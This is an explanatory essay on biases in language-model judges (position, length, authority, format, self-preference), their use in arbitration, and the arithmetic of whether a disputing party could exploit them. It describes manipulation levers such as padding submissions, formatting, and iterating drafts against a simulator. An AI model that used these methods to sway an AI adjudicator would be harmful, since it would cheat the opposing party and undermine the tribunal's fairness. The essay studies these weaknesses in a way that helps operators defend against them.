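# Position, Length, Authority and Self-Preference Biases in Language-Model Judges, and What a Party to a Dispute Could Gain from Them

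## How a language model comes to judge between two parties

A language model is a program that continues a given text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A model used to score texts or choose between them is called a judge model. AI developers have relied on judge models since 2023 to grade chatbots' answers, and since late 2025 a large arbitration body has offered one that drafts decisions in real disputes.

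Judge models respond to the merits of what they read, but also to things unrelated to merit, such as which text comes first and how long it is. This causes measurement error when a developer ranks chatbots. It matters more in a dispute, because each side wants to win and can choose how to write its own text.

### The prompt and the verdict

Everything a judge model has to go on in a particular case reaches it through the prompt, the text that the operator assembles and feeds in. For an invented quarrel over a rental deposit, the prompt might run like this:

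> Decide a dispute about a rental deposit of $1,200. The lease allows the landlord to deduct the cost of damage beyond ordinary wear. Read both submissions, give your reasons in a few sentences, and end with one letter: A if Submission A makes the better case, B if Submission B does, C if neither does.
>
> Submission A (tenant): I lived in the apartment for three years. The carpet had thinned by the door, as any carpet would. I took photographs on my first day and my last. The landlord kept the whole $1,200.
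>
> Submission B (landlord): The carpet had a burn the size of a hand, so I replaced it for $900. The other $300 paid for cleaning. I have both invoices.

A submission is the text that one party gives the judge model. The operator, here a tribunal or an online platform, writes the rest of the prompt. The prompt asks for a pairwise comparison, in which the model sees two submissions together and names the better one or declares a tie. The model writes its reasons and then a letter for its verdict, which ordinary software reads. No separate step strips out style and weighs only the evidence unless the operator adds one. The model predicts what should follow the prompt, and it bases that prediction on the whole prompt, including the order, tone and word count of the submissions as well as the photographs and invoices.

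The verdict C, a tie, needs its own rule. A developer comparing chatbots can simply record a tie, but the $1,200 has to go to someone. Tribunals usually settle an even case by the burden of proof, ruling against the side that had to prove its point. An operator can also forbid ties. The model must then pick a winner even when the merits favor neither side, and irrelevant features probably influence the verdict most in those cases.

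In pointwise scoring, the model sees one text and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. The operator would run the tenant's and the landlord's submissions through separate prompts and compare the scores. The model never sees the two texts together, so their order cannot matter. The comparison is coarser, though, since two decent submissions may both get a 7. The two methods can also disagree. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that a text that scores 5 does not reliably beat one that scores 4 when the same model sees them side by side. A tribunal's choice of method may therefore determine who wins in some cases.

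### From grading chatbots to reading disputes

People began using language models to grade text because the existing methods had drawbacks. Older automatic measures counted how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, which is little use when a question has many good answers. Human graders can handle open questions, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a strong language model could do the grading instead. It introduced MT-Bench, which became the standard test set for this purpose. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided evenly among eight categories, including writing, roleplay, math and coding.

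Their pairwise prompt is much like the one above. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, explain its judgment, and finish with a letter that picks one answer or declares a tie. It also tells the model to ignore the order and length of the answers.

To test the verdicts, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and a human voter both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time. The humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result did a lot to win acceptance for language models as judges.

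The 85% agreement figure is a weaker guide to disputes than it seems. It excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. When ties were included and those reversals were counted as ties, agreement with humans fell to 66%, though humans agreed with each other only 63% of the time. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when one was far better. Parties tend to settle hopeless cases, so the disputes that reach a tribunal are presumably close ones, where agreement would be nearer 70% and the merits alone would give each side a roughly even chance.

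GPT-4's verdicts under pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring differed mostly when one method produced a tie and the other a winner. When GPT-4 picked a winner under both methods, it picked the same one at least 95% of the time. With ties included, the two methods agreed in only 70% of cases.

Zheng and colleagues also ran a test that bears on how a judge model treats a confident party. They gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten math questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as right. It did so in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes because the answers misled it on problems it could solve when asked separately. Asking it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution it had worked out separately cut them to 3. The models of 2026 would rarely get such problems wrong. But a dispute about a burned carpet has no reference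 solution, and most of what the judge model learns about the carpet comes from two people with money at stake. MT-Bench cannot show how judge models behave in such disputes, which is why experiments with opposing legal arguments matter.

### Judge models in arbitration and the courts

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let somebody other than a court decide it, and the decision, called an award, binds them. The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit arbitration provider, opened its "AI arbitrator" to real cases on November 3, 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitral institution had previously deployed a tool to generate awards, and the association trained this one on more than 1,500 construction awards.

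The American Arbitration Association's launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited the tool to two-party construction disputes argued only in writing, where both parties opt in. The tool analyzes the parties' written statements, and each party checks whether the tool has interpreted them correctly. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a human arbitrator then reviews the AI summaries and the parties' comments, and revises the outcome if necessary before issuing the award.

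The association's page for the tool, *AI Arbitrator*, now lists it as available for commercial cases as well as construction ones. Quinn Emanuel treat it as an open question how many parties will choose the tool.

A companion product, the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* (2026), takes one side's submissions and returns a nonbinding simulated decision, so that lawyers can see how an arbitrator might view their case before they file it.

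In other uses, the model does not decide the dispute. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* reports that 66% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case supported using AI to summarize the parties' submissions. Such a summary could still bias the human who reads it if it gives more room to the longer or better formatted submission.

Lawmakers and courts have mostly insisted that a human stay in charge. On June 3, 2026, India's Supreme Court published draft regulations that would require AI in the courts to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", according to the same post. In spring 2026 California was moving to become the first state to ban arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

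The Quebec Superior Court has already thrown out an award on this ground, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. The human arbitrator dismissed the claim because it missed a 90-day deadline in the parties' agreement. To support his decision, he cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed.

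The court asked whether the parties had received the procedure they agreed to, a decision by the arbitrator they chose. It did not consider whether he was right about the deadline, because a Quebec court may not reopen the merits of an award. Since every legal source he relied on was fictitious, the court inferred that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. It set the award aside on April 22, 2026, and ordered the parties to select a new arbitrator within 60 days.

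The arbitrator gives a different account, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). He says he wrote the award himself and only afterward had a legal AI tool add authorities, which he did not check. Mayer Brown calls the ruling the first of its kind on public record.

The ruling does not forbid arbitrators to use AI. The Quebec Superior Court allowed that an award might survive if the AI played a minimal part or touched a less significant issue. The court listed bias among the general risks of AI, but no one in the case alleged that a model had favored one side. The award's citations revealed the problem, and anyone with a legal database can check citations in minutes. If a draft favored the landlord because the landlord's submission was longer, there would be no such evidence of the bias, and the draft's reasons would probably read well.

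### Bias and legitimate preference

A judge model can have good reason to prefer a longer submission. Suppose the tenant adds a paragraph saying that the photographs carry dates and that the landlord's own check-in report mentions a mark on the carpet. These details strengthen the submission, so the judge should favor it more than before. If the tenant instead adds a paragraph about always having been a considerate person who took great care of the apartment, the submission is longer but no stronger, and a judge model that moves toward the tenant shows a bias.

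The general test for a bias is to hold the merits fixed, vary one feature, and see whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues did this for length with 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded items before the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten with every point made twice. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

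The effect of length is unusually easy to isolate, because one can add words without adding information. Other features are harder to separate from merit. A citation that supports a claim is a good reason to believe it, and headings can help a reader find the argument. When Zheng and colleagues tested whether models favor their own answers, GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher under its own judging than under human judging. They did not call this a bias, because they had little data and could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

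Comparing the model's verdicts with human ones does not fully solve the problem either, since people may also be biased toward long and confident answers. What counts as bias also depends on what the operator asks for. If the prompt lists "level of detail" among the criteria, as the MT-Bench prompt does, the model can legitimately favor some of the longer texts.

Four biases have drawn most of the attention, and a fifth also appears in the evidence. Position bias is a tendency to favor the text in a given place, such as the first or the second. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favor longer text whose extra words add nothing. Authority bias is a tendency to favor claims that carry citations, credentials or prestigious names, whether or not these support the claims. Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favor its own text more than the quality justifies. A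 related tendency, family preference, extends to text from related models by the same developer. The fifth bias is format bias, a tendency to favor headings, bullet points and bold type when the content is the same.

A party could exploit some of these biases without any technical skill. A simple lever is a feature that a party can set once, with almost no effort or expense and without testing it on the judge, and that raises its chance of winning. Adding headings because models are said to favor them might qualify, as might having a particular company's chatbot polish the text. In an optimized attack, the party tries version after version against the judge model, or a copy of it, and keeps whatever wins, even if that is a string of words no human would find persuasive. The two can be hard to separate in practice. According to the law firm Dechert, the Resolution Simulator uses the same AI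 reasoning as the AI arbitrator. A party that ran ten drafts through the simulator and filed the most successful one would therefore have begun to optimize.

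## From a measured bias to a better chance of winning

Suppose the tenant in the deposit dispute reads that judge models favor longer text, and adds two pages to the submission before filing it. For the extra pages to improve the tenant's chance of winning, six things have to be true:

1. The judge model in use has the bias.
2. The tenant can know beforehand which way the bias points.
3. The tenant controls the feature, here the length of the submission.
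4. The landlord does not do the same thing.
5. The case is close enough for a small push to change the winner.
6. Nobody detects the padding and holds it against the tenant.

Most research on judge models addresses the first two premises. Whether the others hold depends on the tribunal's procedure, the opponent and the case, so a large bias in a published table may help a party very little.

### What happens if a premise is false

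Extra pages are wasted effort if the judge has no length bias, which could easily be the case because models differ a lot. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers in which one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts. Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer version, while GPT-4o was close to neutral. A tribunal may not disclose which model it uses, and even if it does, the company that runs the model can change it without notice. For this reason, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe their results for 21 judges as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026.

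A tenant who guesses the direction of a length bias wrong does worse than before an unbiased judge, because the extra pages then help the landlord. In Soumik's test, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter version. For position, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that some of their fifteen judges favored the first text and others the second. A party that thinks both directions equally likely gains nothing on average. Suppose, for illustration, that the tenant estimates a 60% chance that the judge favors length, 30% that it is neutral and 10% that it favors brevity, and that the effect is 20 percentage points either way. The expected gain is 0.6 × 20 − 0.1 × 20, or 10 points, half of what a study of a length-favoring judge would suggest.

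A party can exploit a biased judge more easily if its verdicts are consistent than if they are erratic, because the bias is present in every case. Norman and colleagues found two models that gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts and also had a strong position bias.

Whether a party can control the feature that biases the judge depends on the procedure. A party usually decides how long its submission is, what it cites and which chatbot helps to write it, but the operator can impose a page limit or a standard template. The operator also decides which submission comes first in the prompt. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) has two AI advocates argue appeals before a judge model and puts their arguments in random order. If a tribunal did the same, a party would have no way to use the judge's position bias, even if it knew everything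 about it.

Trying to exploit a judge's bias can hurt a party if the judge notices. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, and it chose the more elaborate answer every time. When they padded answers with obvious filler instead, the model penalized the padding. A party therefore can't assume that longer text will win, even with this one model. A human reviewer may also lose patience with padding, and a false citation can damage a party's credibility on every other point. Good formatting carries little risk of this kind, since a tribunal is unlikely to penalize a party for using headings.

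The remaining two premises, about the opponent and the closeness of the case, need some arithmetic. So does the bias, because researchers measure it in several ways that do not convert directly to a chance of winning.

### The measures

For position, the simplest measure is the share of wins for the first text. Call each run of the judge on one pair in one order a presentation. Then

first text's win share = presentations won by the first text ÷ all presentations

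with a tie counting as half a win. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, each text occupies each place once, so an unbiased judge comes out at 50% however good or bad the texts are. If it sees each pair only once, the better texts may happen to come first more often, and the share then mixes quality with position.

Norman and colleagues report the absolute difference between this share and 50%, which gives the size of the bias but not which position a party should want. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges in seven languages, keeps the direction by averaging scores of +1 when the first text wins, −1 when the second wins and 0 for a tie.

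The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the two texts trade places:

flip rate = pairs with a changed verdict ÷ all pairs judged in both orders

Studies differ on whether a change from a win to a tie counts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the name differently, for how often a judge's verdict varies when it is given the same prompt again with the order unchanged.

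For features other than position, the most useful measure is the signed bias score. Researchers build pairs of texts that are equal on the merits, give one text in each pair the feature under test, and compute

signed bias score = share of verdicts for the text with the feature − share for the other text

The score runs from −1 to +1. If a judge compares 50 pairs and picks the longer text 30 times, picks the shorter text 10 times and calls a tie 10 times, the score is 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40. Splitting the ties evenly gives the longer text 35 wins out of 50, or 70%. In general, the chance of winning an even case is 50% plus half the score.

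Splitting the ties is an assumption, and it matters when a tribunal has to name a winner. A judge that picks the longer text in 40% of pairs and calls the other 60% ties also scores +0.40. If the operator forbids ties, that judge might choose at random in the tied cases, which again gives 70%, or it might always choose the longer text. The published score is the same for all of these possibilities.

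Sample size is another limit, since Soumik used 50 pairs to test length bias. If there are no ties, a score of +0.24 has a margin of error of about 0.27 either way, so it is compatible with no bias. Scores of +0.40 and above are clearly positive. Claude's score of −0.12, a lean toward shorter text, may be due to chance.

The last common measure is a correlation. Researchers take pairs of existing texts and compute how closely the verdict is related to how much longer the first text is than the second. The result ranges from −1 to +1. A party cannot work out from this correlation how much adding 200 words would change its chance of winning.

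### Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone

Measuring length bias by correlation rather than by experiment can change the conclusion. Norman and colleagues measured it as a correlation on MT-Bench and found less than 0.011 for all 21 judges, including 0.0011 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Soumik's experiment, the same two models had signed scores of +0.44 and +0.40. A party that read only one of these studies would either conclude that length is irrelevant or start padding, depending on which one it read.

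Part of the explanation is that Soumik's pairs were meant to differ only in length, while the MT-Bench answers also differ in accuracy, tone and much else. Large differences in quality can outweigh a preference for length that would decide between two equally good answers.

Still, correlations that close to zero are odd. People often have good reason to prefer longer answers, and human annotators chose the longer text in 60.2% of the pairs that Mikhailov and colleagues collected. An unbiased judge would show a clearly positive correlation on pairs like those. A value near zero could mean that a dislike of length is offsetting the effect of quality, or that the measure is insensitive. Mikhailov and colleagues handle this better by comparing judges with people on the same pairs. Their judges chose the longer text 64.9% of the time, 4.7 points more often than the annotators. But the researchers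 point out that length and content vary together in their data, so even this gap may not be caused by length itself.

A simple comparison can also overstate a bias. *RATE* (2024) examines reward models, which score text and are mostly used to train chatbots. It has a language model rewrite a text to change one attribute, such as length, and then rewrite the result to change that attribute back. It compares the two rewrites with each other and leaves out the original, because rewriting also fixes typos and makes other small changes that would get mixed up with the effect of the attribute. With this method, much of the length bias found by simple comparisons appeared to be an artifact.

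Xu and colleagues prove that the problem does not go away with more data. They describe a judge with this formula:

chance that the first text wins = σ(θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the qualities of the two texts. Each x is 1 if the corresponding text is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, so c measures the judge's preference for elaborate texts. The last term, κ, measures its preference for the text that comes first. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into 0.5.

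Adding 1 to the quality of every elaborate text and subtracting 1 from c leaves every predicted verdict the same, because the two changes cancel. We therefore cannot tell from the verdicts whether elaborate texts are better or the judge merely likes elaboration. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Every value of c they tried fitted the data equally well, and increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold did not help.

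Writing the same content twice, once tersely and once at length, does help. The quality terms then cancel when the judge compares the two versions, leaving c plus the position effect. Swapping the order reveals the position effect. With this design, the data did support some values of c more than others, and the difference in support grew with the sample.

Correcting for length can also make results worse when the longer texts really are better. Xu and colleagues applied such a correction to machine-written summaries in which the longer ones were better, according to human ratings. The share of the best summaries that the method found fell from 52% to 43%.

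An experiment can mislead if it doesn't control for other factors. In Soumik's length test, the longer text came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and an earlier version of the analysis tallied verdicts by position instead of length, which distorted the length scores. Soumik also used a language model to write the longer versions, so the results may not carry over to a lawyer's padding. I still expect controlled rewrites to be the better guide for a party writing a submission, because they resemble the party's choice of whether to add pages to the same case.

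Position is the easiest bias to measure this way. When the operator swaps two submissions, only their order changes, so every swap is a small controlled experiment.

### How much of the flip rate a party can use

A hypothetical judge decides 100 cases twice each, once with each party first, and there are no ties. In 80 cases the same party wins both times. In 15 cases whoever comes second wins both times, and in 5 cases whoever comes first does.

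| Cases | Result of the two presentations | Wins for the first text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | The same party wins both | 80 of 160 |
| 15 | The second text wins both | 0 of 30 |
| 5 | The first text wins both | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | | 90 of 200 |

The verdict changes in 20 of the 100 cases, a flip rate of 20%. The text shown first wins 90 of the 200 presentations (45%), and the text shown second wins the other 110 (55%). A party that could move from first to second would therefore raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points on average. The move would turn 15 losses into wins and 5 wins into losses, a net gain of 10 wins in 100 cases.

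In general,

gain from the better place = 2 × the distance of the first text's win share from 50%

The distance from 50% here is 5 points, and moving from the worse place to the better one gains a party 10. A party that would otherwise get a random place starts from 50%, so securing second place gains it only 5 points.

The flip rate is only an upper limit on what a party can gain from position. If the 20 flips split evenly, 10 toward the first text and 10 toward the second, neither position is better and the gain is zero. If all 20 go to the second text, the gain is 20 points. In the example, where the flips split 15 to 5, half of the flip rate is a predictable advantage. The other half is instability that no party can plan on, because a party cannot tell whether its own case is one of the 15 or one of the 5. The twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested showed the same mixture.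 On average, the text shown first won in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the text shown second did so in 4.2%.

Soumik similarly distinguishes position bias, which favors one place overall, from position sensitivity, which is any tendency to change the verdict when the order changes. All five of Soumik's judges had almost no position bias on pairs of identical texts. This is a weak test for disputes because identical texts make a tie the obvious verdict, while a tie is harder to recognize when two submissions are different but equally good.

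Some verdicts change between runs by chance, regardless of order. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts between runs at a common setting. If a judge's verdict on a case is effectively a coin toss, judging the case in both orders will produce an apparent flip half the time. These flips favor the first and second text equally often, so they raise the flip rate without changing the gain.

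Other flips do follow from the details of the case. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four judge models while each read a pair in one order. The classifiers predicted better than chance whether the verdict would change in the other order. An operator with access to the model's internals could use this to find verdicts that are likely to change with the order. A party ordinarily has neither that access nor the opponent's final submission.

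### Why closeness matters

A bias measured on equal pairs shows what happens when the merits favor neither side. To estimate its effect on other cases, one needs a model of how bias and merit combine. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use one that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977 for paired comparisons in general:

log-odds that text A beats text B = score of A − score of B ± b

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The position effect, b, is added to the log-odds when A comes first and subtracted when A comes second. It is the same size in every case, whatever the merits. Xu and colleagues' formula has the same structure, with an extra term for elaboration.

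This illustration assumes such a constant shift in the log-odds. A signed bias score of +0.40, with ties split evenly, raises the chance of winning an even case from 50% to 70%. The odds rise from 1 to 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.33. Because adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a constant, the bias also multiplies the odds by about 2.33 in every other case.

| Chance on the merits | Chance with the lever | Gain |
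| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 2% | 1 point |
| 10% | about 21% | 11 points |
| 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 90% | about 95% | 5 points |

A hopeless case remains hopeless even when the judge's bias favors it. A party with a 30% chance of winning gains as much from the bias as a party with an even chance, and a party with a 10% chance gains about twice as much as its opponent would from the same bias. The bias therefore helps a party most when its case is even or somewhat weak.

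Exploiting two biases together raises the chance of winning by less than the sum of their separate effects. If length and formatting each had a score of +0.40 and their effects on the odds multiplied, the odds of winning an even case would be 2.33 × 2.33, or about 5.4 to 1. That is an 84% chance, compared with the 90% that adding 20 percentage points twice would give. Real judges may not combine biases this way.

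Some evidence supports the general pattern. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that position bias is strongest when the two texts are of similar quality. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) checked for position bias only on a pair of models of very different strength, and it warns that a position effect could still exist between nearly tied models. A tribunal that tests its judge only on easy cases could likewise miss a bias that matters in hard ones. It is less certain that the shift is constant, especially for length and citations, which may matter more in some kinds of dispute than in others.

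Suttle and Lillis chose appeals on which the human judges had split, reasoning that competent decision-makers will get an easy question right whatever the advocates say. They also note that split cases have no agreed right answer. A bias is therefore hard to catch in the cases where it has the most influence, because nobody can show that the verdict was wrong.

### When both sides pull the same lever

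The table above assumes that the opponent does nothing. Suppose the landlord can also add two pages, with the same effect. The tenant's chance of winning is then 70% if only the tenant adds pages, 30% if only the landlord does, and back to 50% if both do, because the shifts cancel.

Padding raises the tenant's chance of winning by 20 points whatever the landlord does, from 50% to 70% if the landlord doesn't pad and from 30% to 50% if the landlord does. With $1,200 at stake, 20 points are worth $240 on average, so padding is worthwhile if it costs the tenant less than that in time and money. The landlord faces the same choice. If both act in their own interest, both pad, and each pays for the extra pages without becoming more likely to win. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

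In human arbitration, a party can try to improve its chance of winning by hiring a lawyer. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied this in 814 wage disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. The arbitrator had to choose one side's proposal without compromise, much as a judge model does in a pairwise comparison without ties.

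| Who uses the lever | Tenant's chance (invented) | Employer's win rate in New Jersey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side | 50% | 41% |
| Only the tenant or employer | 70% | 71% |
| Only the landlord or union | 30% | 19% |
| Both sides | 50% | 45% |

The employers' win rate when both sides had lawyers was not significantly different from their rate when neither did. Allowing for how aggressive the two proposals were, a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. Lawyers' fees were about $5,000 for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer, while Ashenfelter and colleagues put the lasting value of a 1% raise at $2,000 to $3,000 per officer. So hiring a lawyer was worthwhile for each side in all but the smallest disputes, and over the years nearly everyone did it.

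These figures are correlations from records, and the parties that hired lawyers may have had better cases to begin with. Lawyers can also improve the merits of a case, which padding a submission does not do. Ashenfelter and colleagues find some evidence that in the early years lawyers talked their clients into more reasonable positions.

Length, citations and the choice of chatbot all fit this pattern, because both parties can use them. If a judge favors text by its own model, both can have that model polish their submissions. Everyone still has more pages to read and more citations to check, and the parties may also have to pay for a subscription. The nearest evidence from language models comes from web search. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested methods of rewriting web pages so that AI search engines would feature them more prominently. Most methods did little, and the overall gains shrank as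 more competitors adopted the methods.

The effects seldom cancel completely, because one side often knows more or acts sooner. In New Jersey the unions had lawyers in 83% of cases and the employers in 62%, which may help explain why employers won 39% overall. A landlord company with hundreds of deposit disputes could notice which submissions tend to win, while a tenant with one dispute could not. A party that files second can also match the length of the first submission, unless the tribunal has both sides file at once.

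Position works differently because only one submission can come first, so the party in the worse place cannot match the other's advantage. *C-SEO Bench* found that moving a page higher in the text the model reads helped it much more than rewriting it did. If a tribunal used the invented judge with the 45% win share and always put the claimant first, claimants would win 10 percentage points less often than respondents with equally good cases. A landlord could then benefit by keeping the deposit and waiting for the tenant to file. Assigning the places at random would give both sides an equal chance of the better place, but in the 20 cases out of 100 where the verdict depends on the order, the draw would still decide who gets the $1,200.

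## Favoring the text that comes first or second

A random draw for first place matters to the tenant and the landlord only if the judge has a position bias, meaning that it consistently favors one of the two places. Judges also change their verdicts by chance, and Norman and colleagues ran the same prompts three to five times, so their results can be used to separate chance from position bias. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers traded places, and MiniMax's M2.7 on 18.1%. But two runs of an identical prompt disagreed only about 1% of the time for Qwen, against roughly 11% for M2.7, so order accounts for nearly all of Qwen's flips, while chance could account for more than half of M2.7's.

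Position bias concerns the order of two finished texts. In a live exchange, the order of speaking changes what the later speakers say, because they have read the earlier ones. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three AI agents, one running on a stronger model than the other two, discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then vote. When the two sides had started from different answers and the group settled on one of them, it chose the stronger agent's answer 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The two effects can point in opposite directions. Xu, Hooi and Qiao cite an experiment in which agents wrote their views independently and only the placement varied, and there the later views had more influence.

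A dispute can involve both effects, since a respondent usually reads the claim before answering it. But the agents in this experiment could change their positions, whereas a landlord will not start arguing for the tenant after reading the tenant's claim, so the 21-point difference is a poor estimate of what a party gains by filing first.

### The early studies

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that reordering the answers alone could change which chatbot ChatGPT or GPT-4 ranked higher. Norman and colleagues put the flip rates in this and later work at 25% to 50%.

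Zheng and colleagues designed a harder test in the same year. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice to get pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent in both orders | Favored the first | Favored the second | Approximate gain from first place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 75 points |
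| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 49 points |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 25 points |

The last column is the share that favored the first answer minus the share that favored the second. All three judges leaned toward the first answer. Even with GPT-4, the best of them, moving an answer from second position to first raised its chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

Consistency also varied with the subject of the question. Verdicts were consistent in 86% of cases for math and for coding, but in only 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. A dispute over ordinary wear on a carpet is more like the writing and humanities questions, since no calculation settles it.

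In one example, GPT-4 judged two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It chose the first because it was "more detailed" and covered a wider range of topics. After the answers swapped places, it chose the other one, which now came first, for the same reasons. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the order mattered.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 15 judges in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which is separate from Soumik's paper with the same main title. They compared answers from 30 chatbots with those of one baseline chatbot on MT-Bench, and did something similar on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. They report over 150,000 judgments in the abstract but more than 100,000 in the body of the paper.

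In an initial test that repeated a sample of the prompts three times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3-70B gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time, so chance could not explain most of the changes in their verdicts when the order of the answers was switched. On MT-Bench, these three models gave the same verdict in both orders in 80% to 82% of cases, compared with 57% for Claude 3 Haiku.

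Shi and colleagues also scored the direction of each judge's bias, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first text to +1 for one that always picks the second. On MT-Bench, 11 of the 15 judges leaned toward the second text, some only slightly, so the preference for the first text seen in the 2023 results does not generalize to most of these judges.

### Where the bias might come from

Judge models process text from left to right, using a mechanism called attention that lets them draw on earlier words but not later ones. A model therefore processes the first submission without the second, and the second in light of the first. It can draw on both when it writes the verdict. The first submission could gain influence by shaping how the model reads the second, and the second could gain influence by being closer to the verdict.

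Zheng and colleagues suspected that either this left-to-right design or the training data caused position bias, but they tested neither explanation. Later evidence suggests that the design is not the full explanation. Models that all read from left to right favor different positions, so something in their training must matter as well. If distance from the verdict were the main cause, longer texts would probably make the bias worse, but Shi and colleagues found only a very weak relationship between length and position bias. None of this evidence comes from measuring attention directly.

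Part of the bias may come from the label rather than the position. In a standard pairwise prompt the first text is always called A, so swapping the texts cannot separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter. Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt. Claude-v1 had favored the first answer in 75% of cases, but with the new names it favored the first in 11.2% and the second in 28.7%, so much of its apparent position bias came from the name "Assistant A". Renaming hardly changed GPT-4's results.

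Position bias depends partly on a model's capability. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) are generally more biased, and that the bias nearly disappears when a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The study looked at the order of answer options and of pieces of information, and weighing two opposing submissions is a different task.

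Judges' tendency to flip on close cases, changing their verdict when the order is swapped, is easier to explain than the bias itself. If position shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, a large difference in quality outweighs the shift in both orders, so the judge flips mostly when the texts are close in quality. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-4 was consistent in 98.8% of cases when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a closer rival. Shi and colleagues report the same pattern across their judges, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured the difference in quality by the judge's own win rates and counted every inconsistent verdict as a tie. A judge that flips often will therefore make two chatbots look evenly matched even if they are not.

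### Twenty-one judges in spring 2026

Norman and colleagues provide the broadest recent measurements. They showed 21 judges from nine developers the 2,391 MT-Bench pairs in both orders, using one prompt template and setting the randomness in the models' output to its minimum. Doubling their published bias should give the gain from moving from the worse position to the better one. The table also gives flip rates, where available (17 judges), on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items with objectively correct answers.

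| Judge | Published bias | Bias doubled, in points | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.4 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 1.6 | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 2.6 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 3.0 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
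| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 4.0 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.037 | 7.4 | 5.2% | 11.5% |
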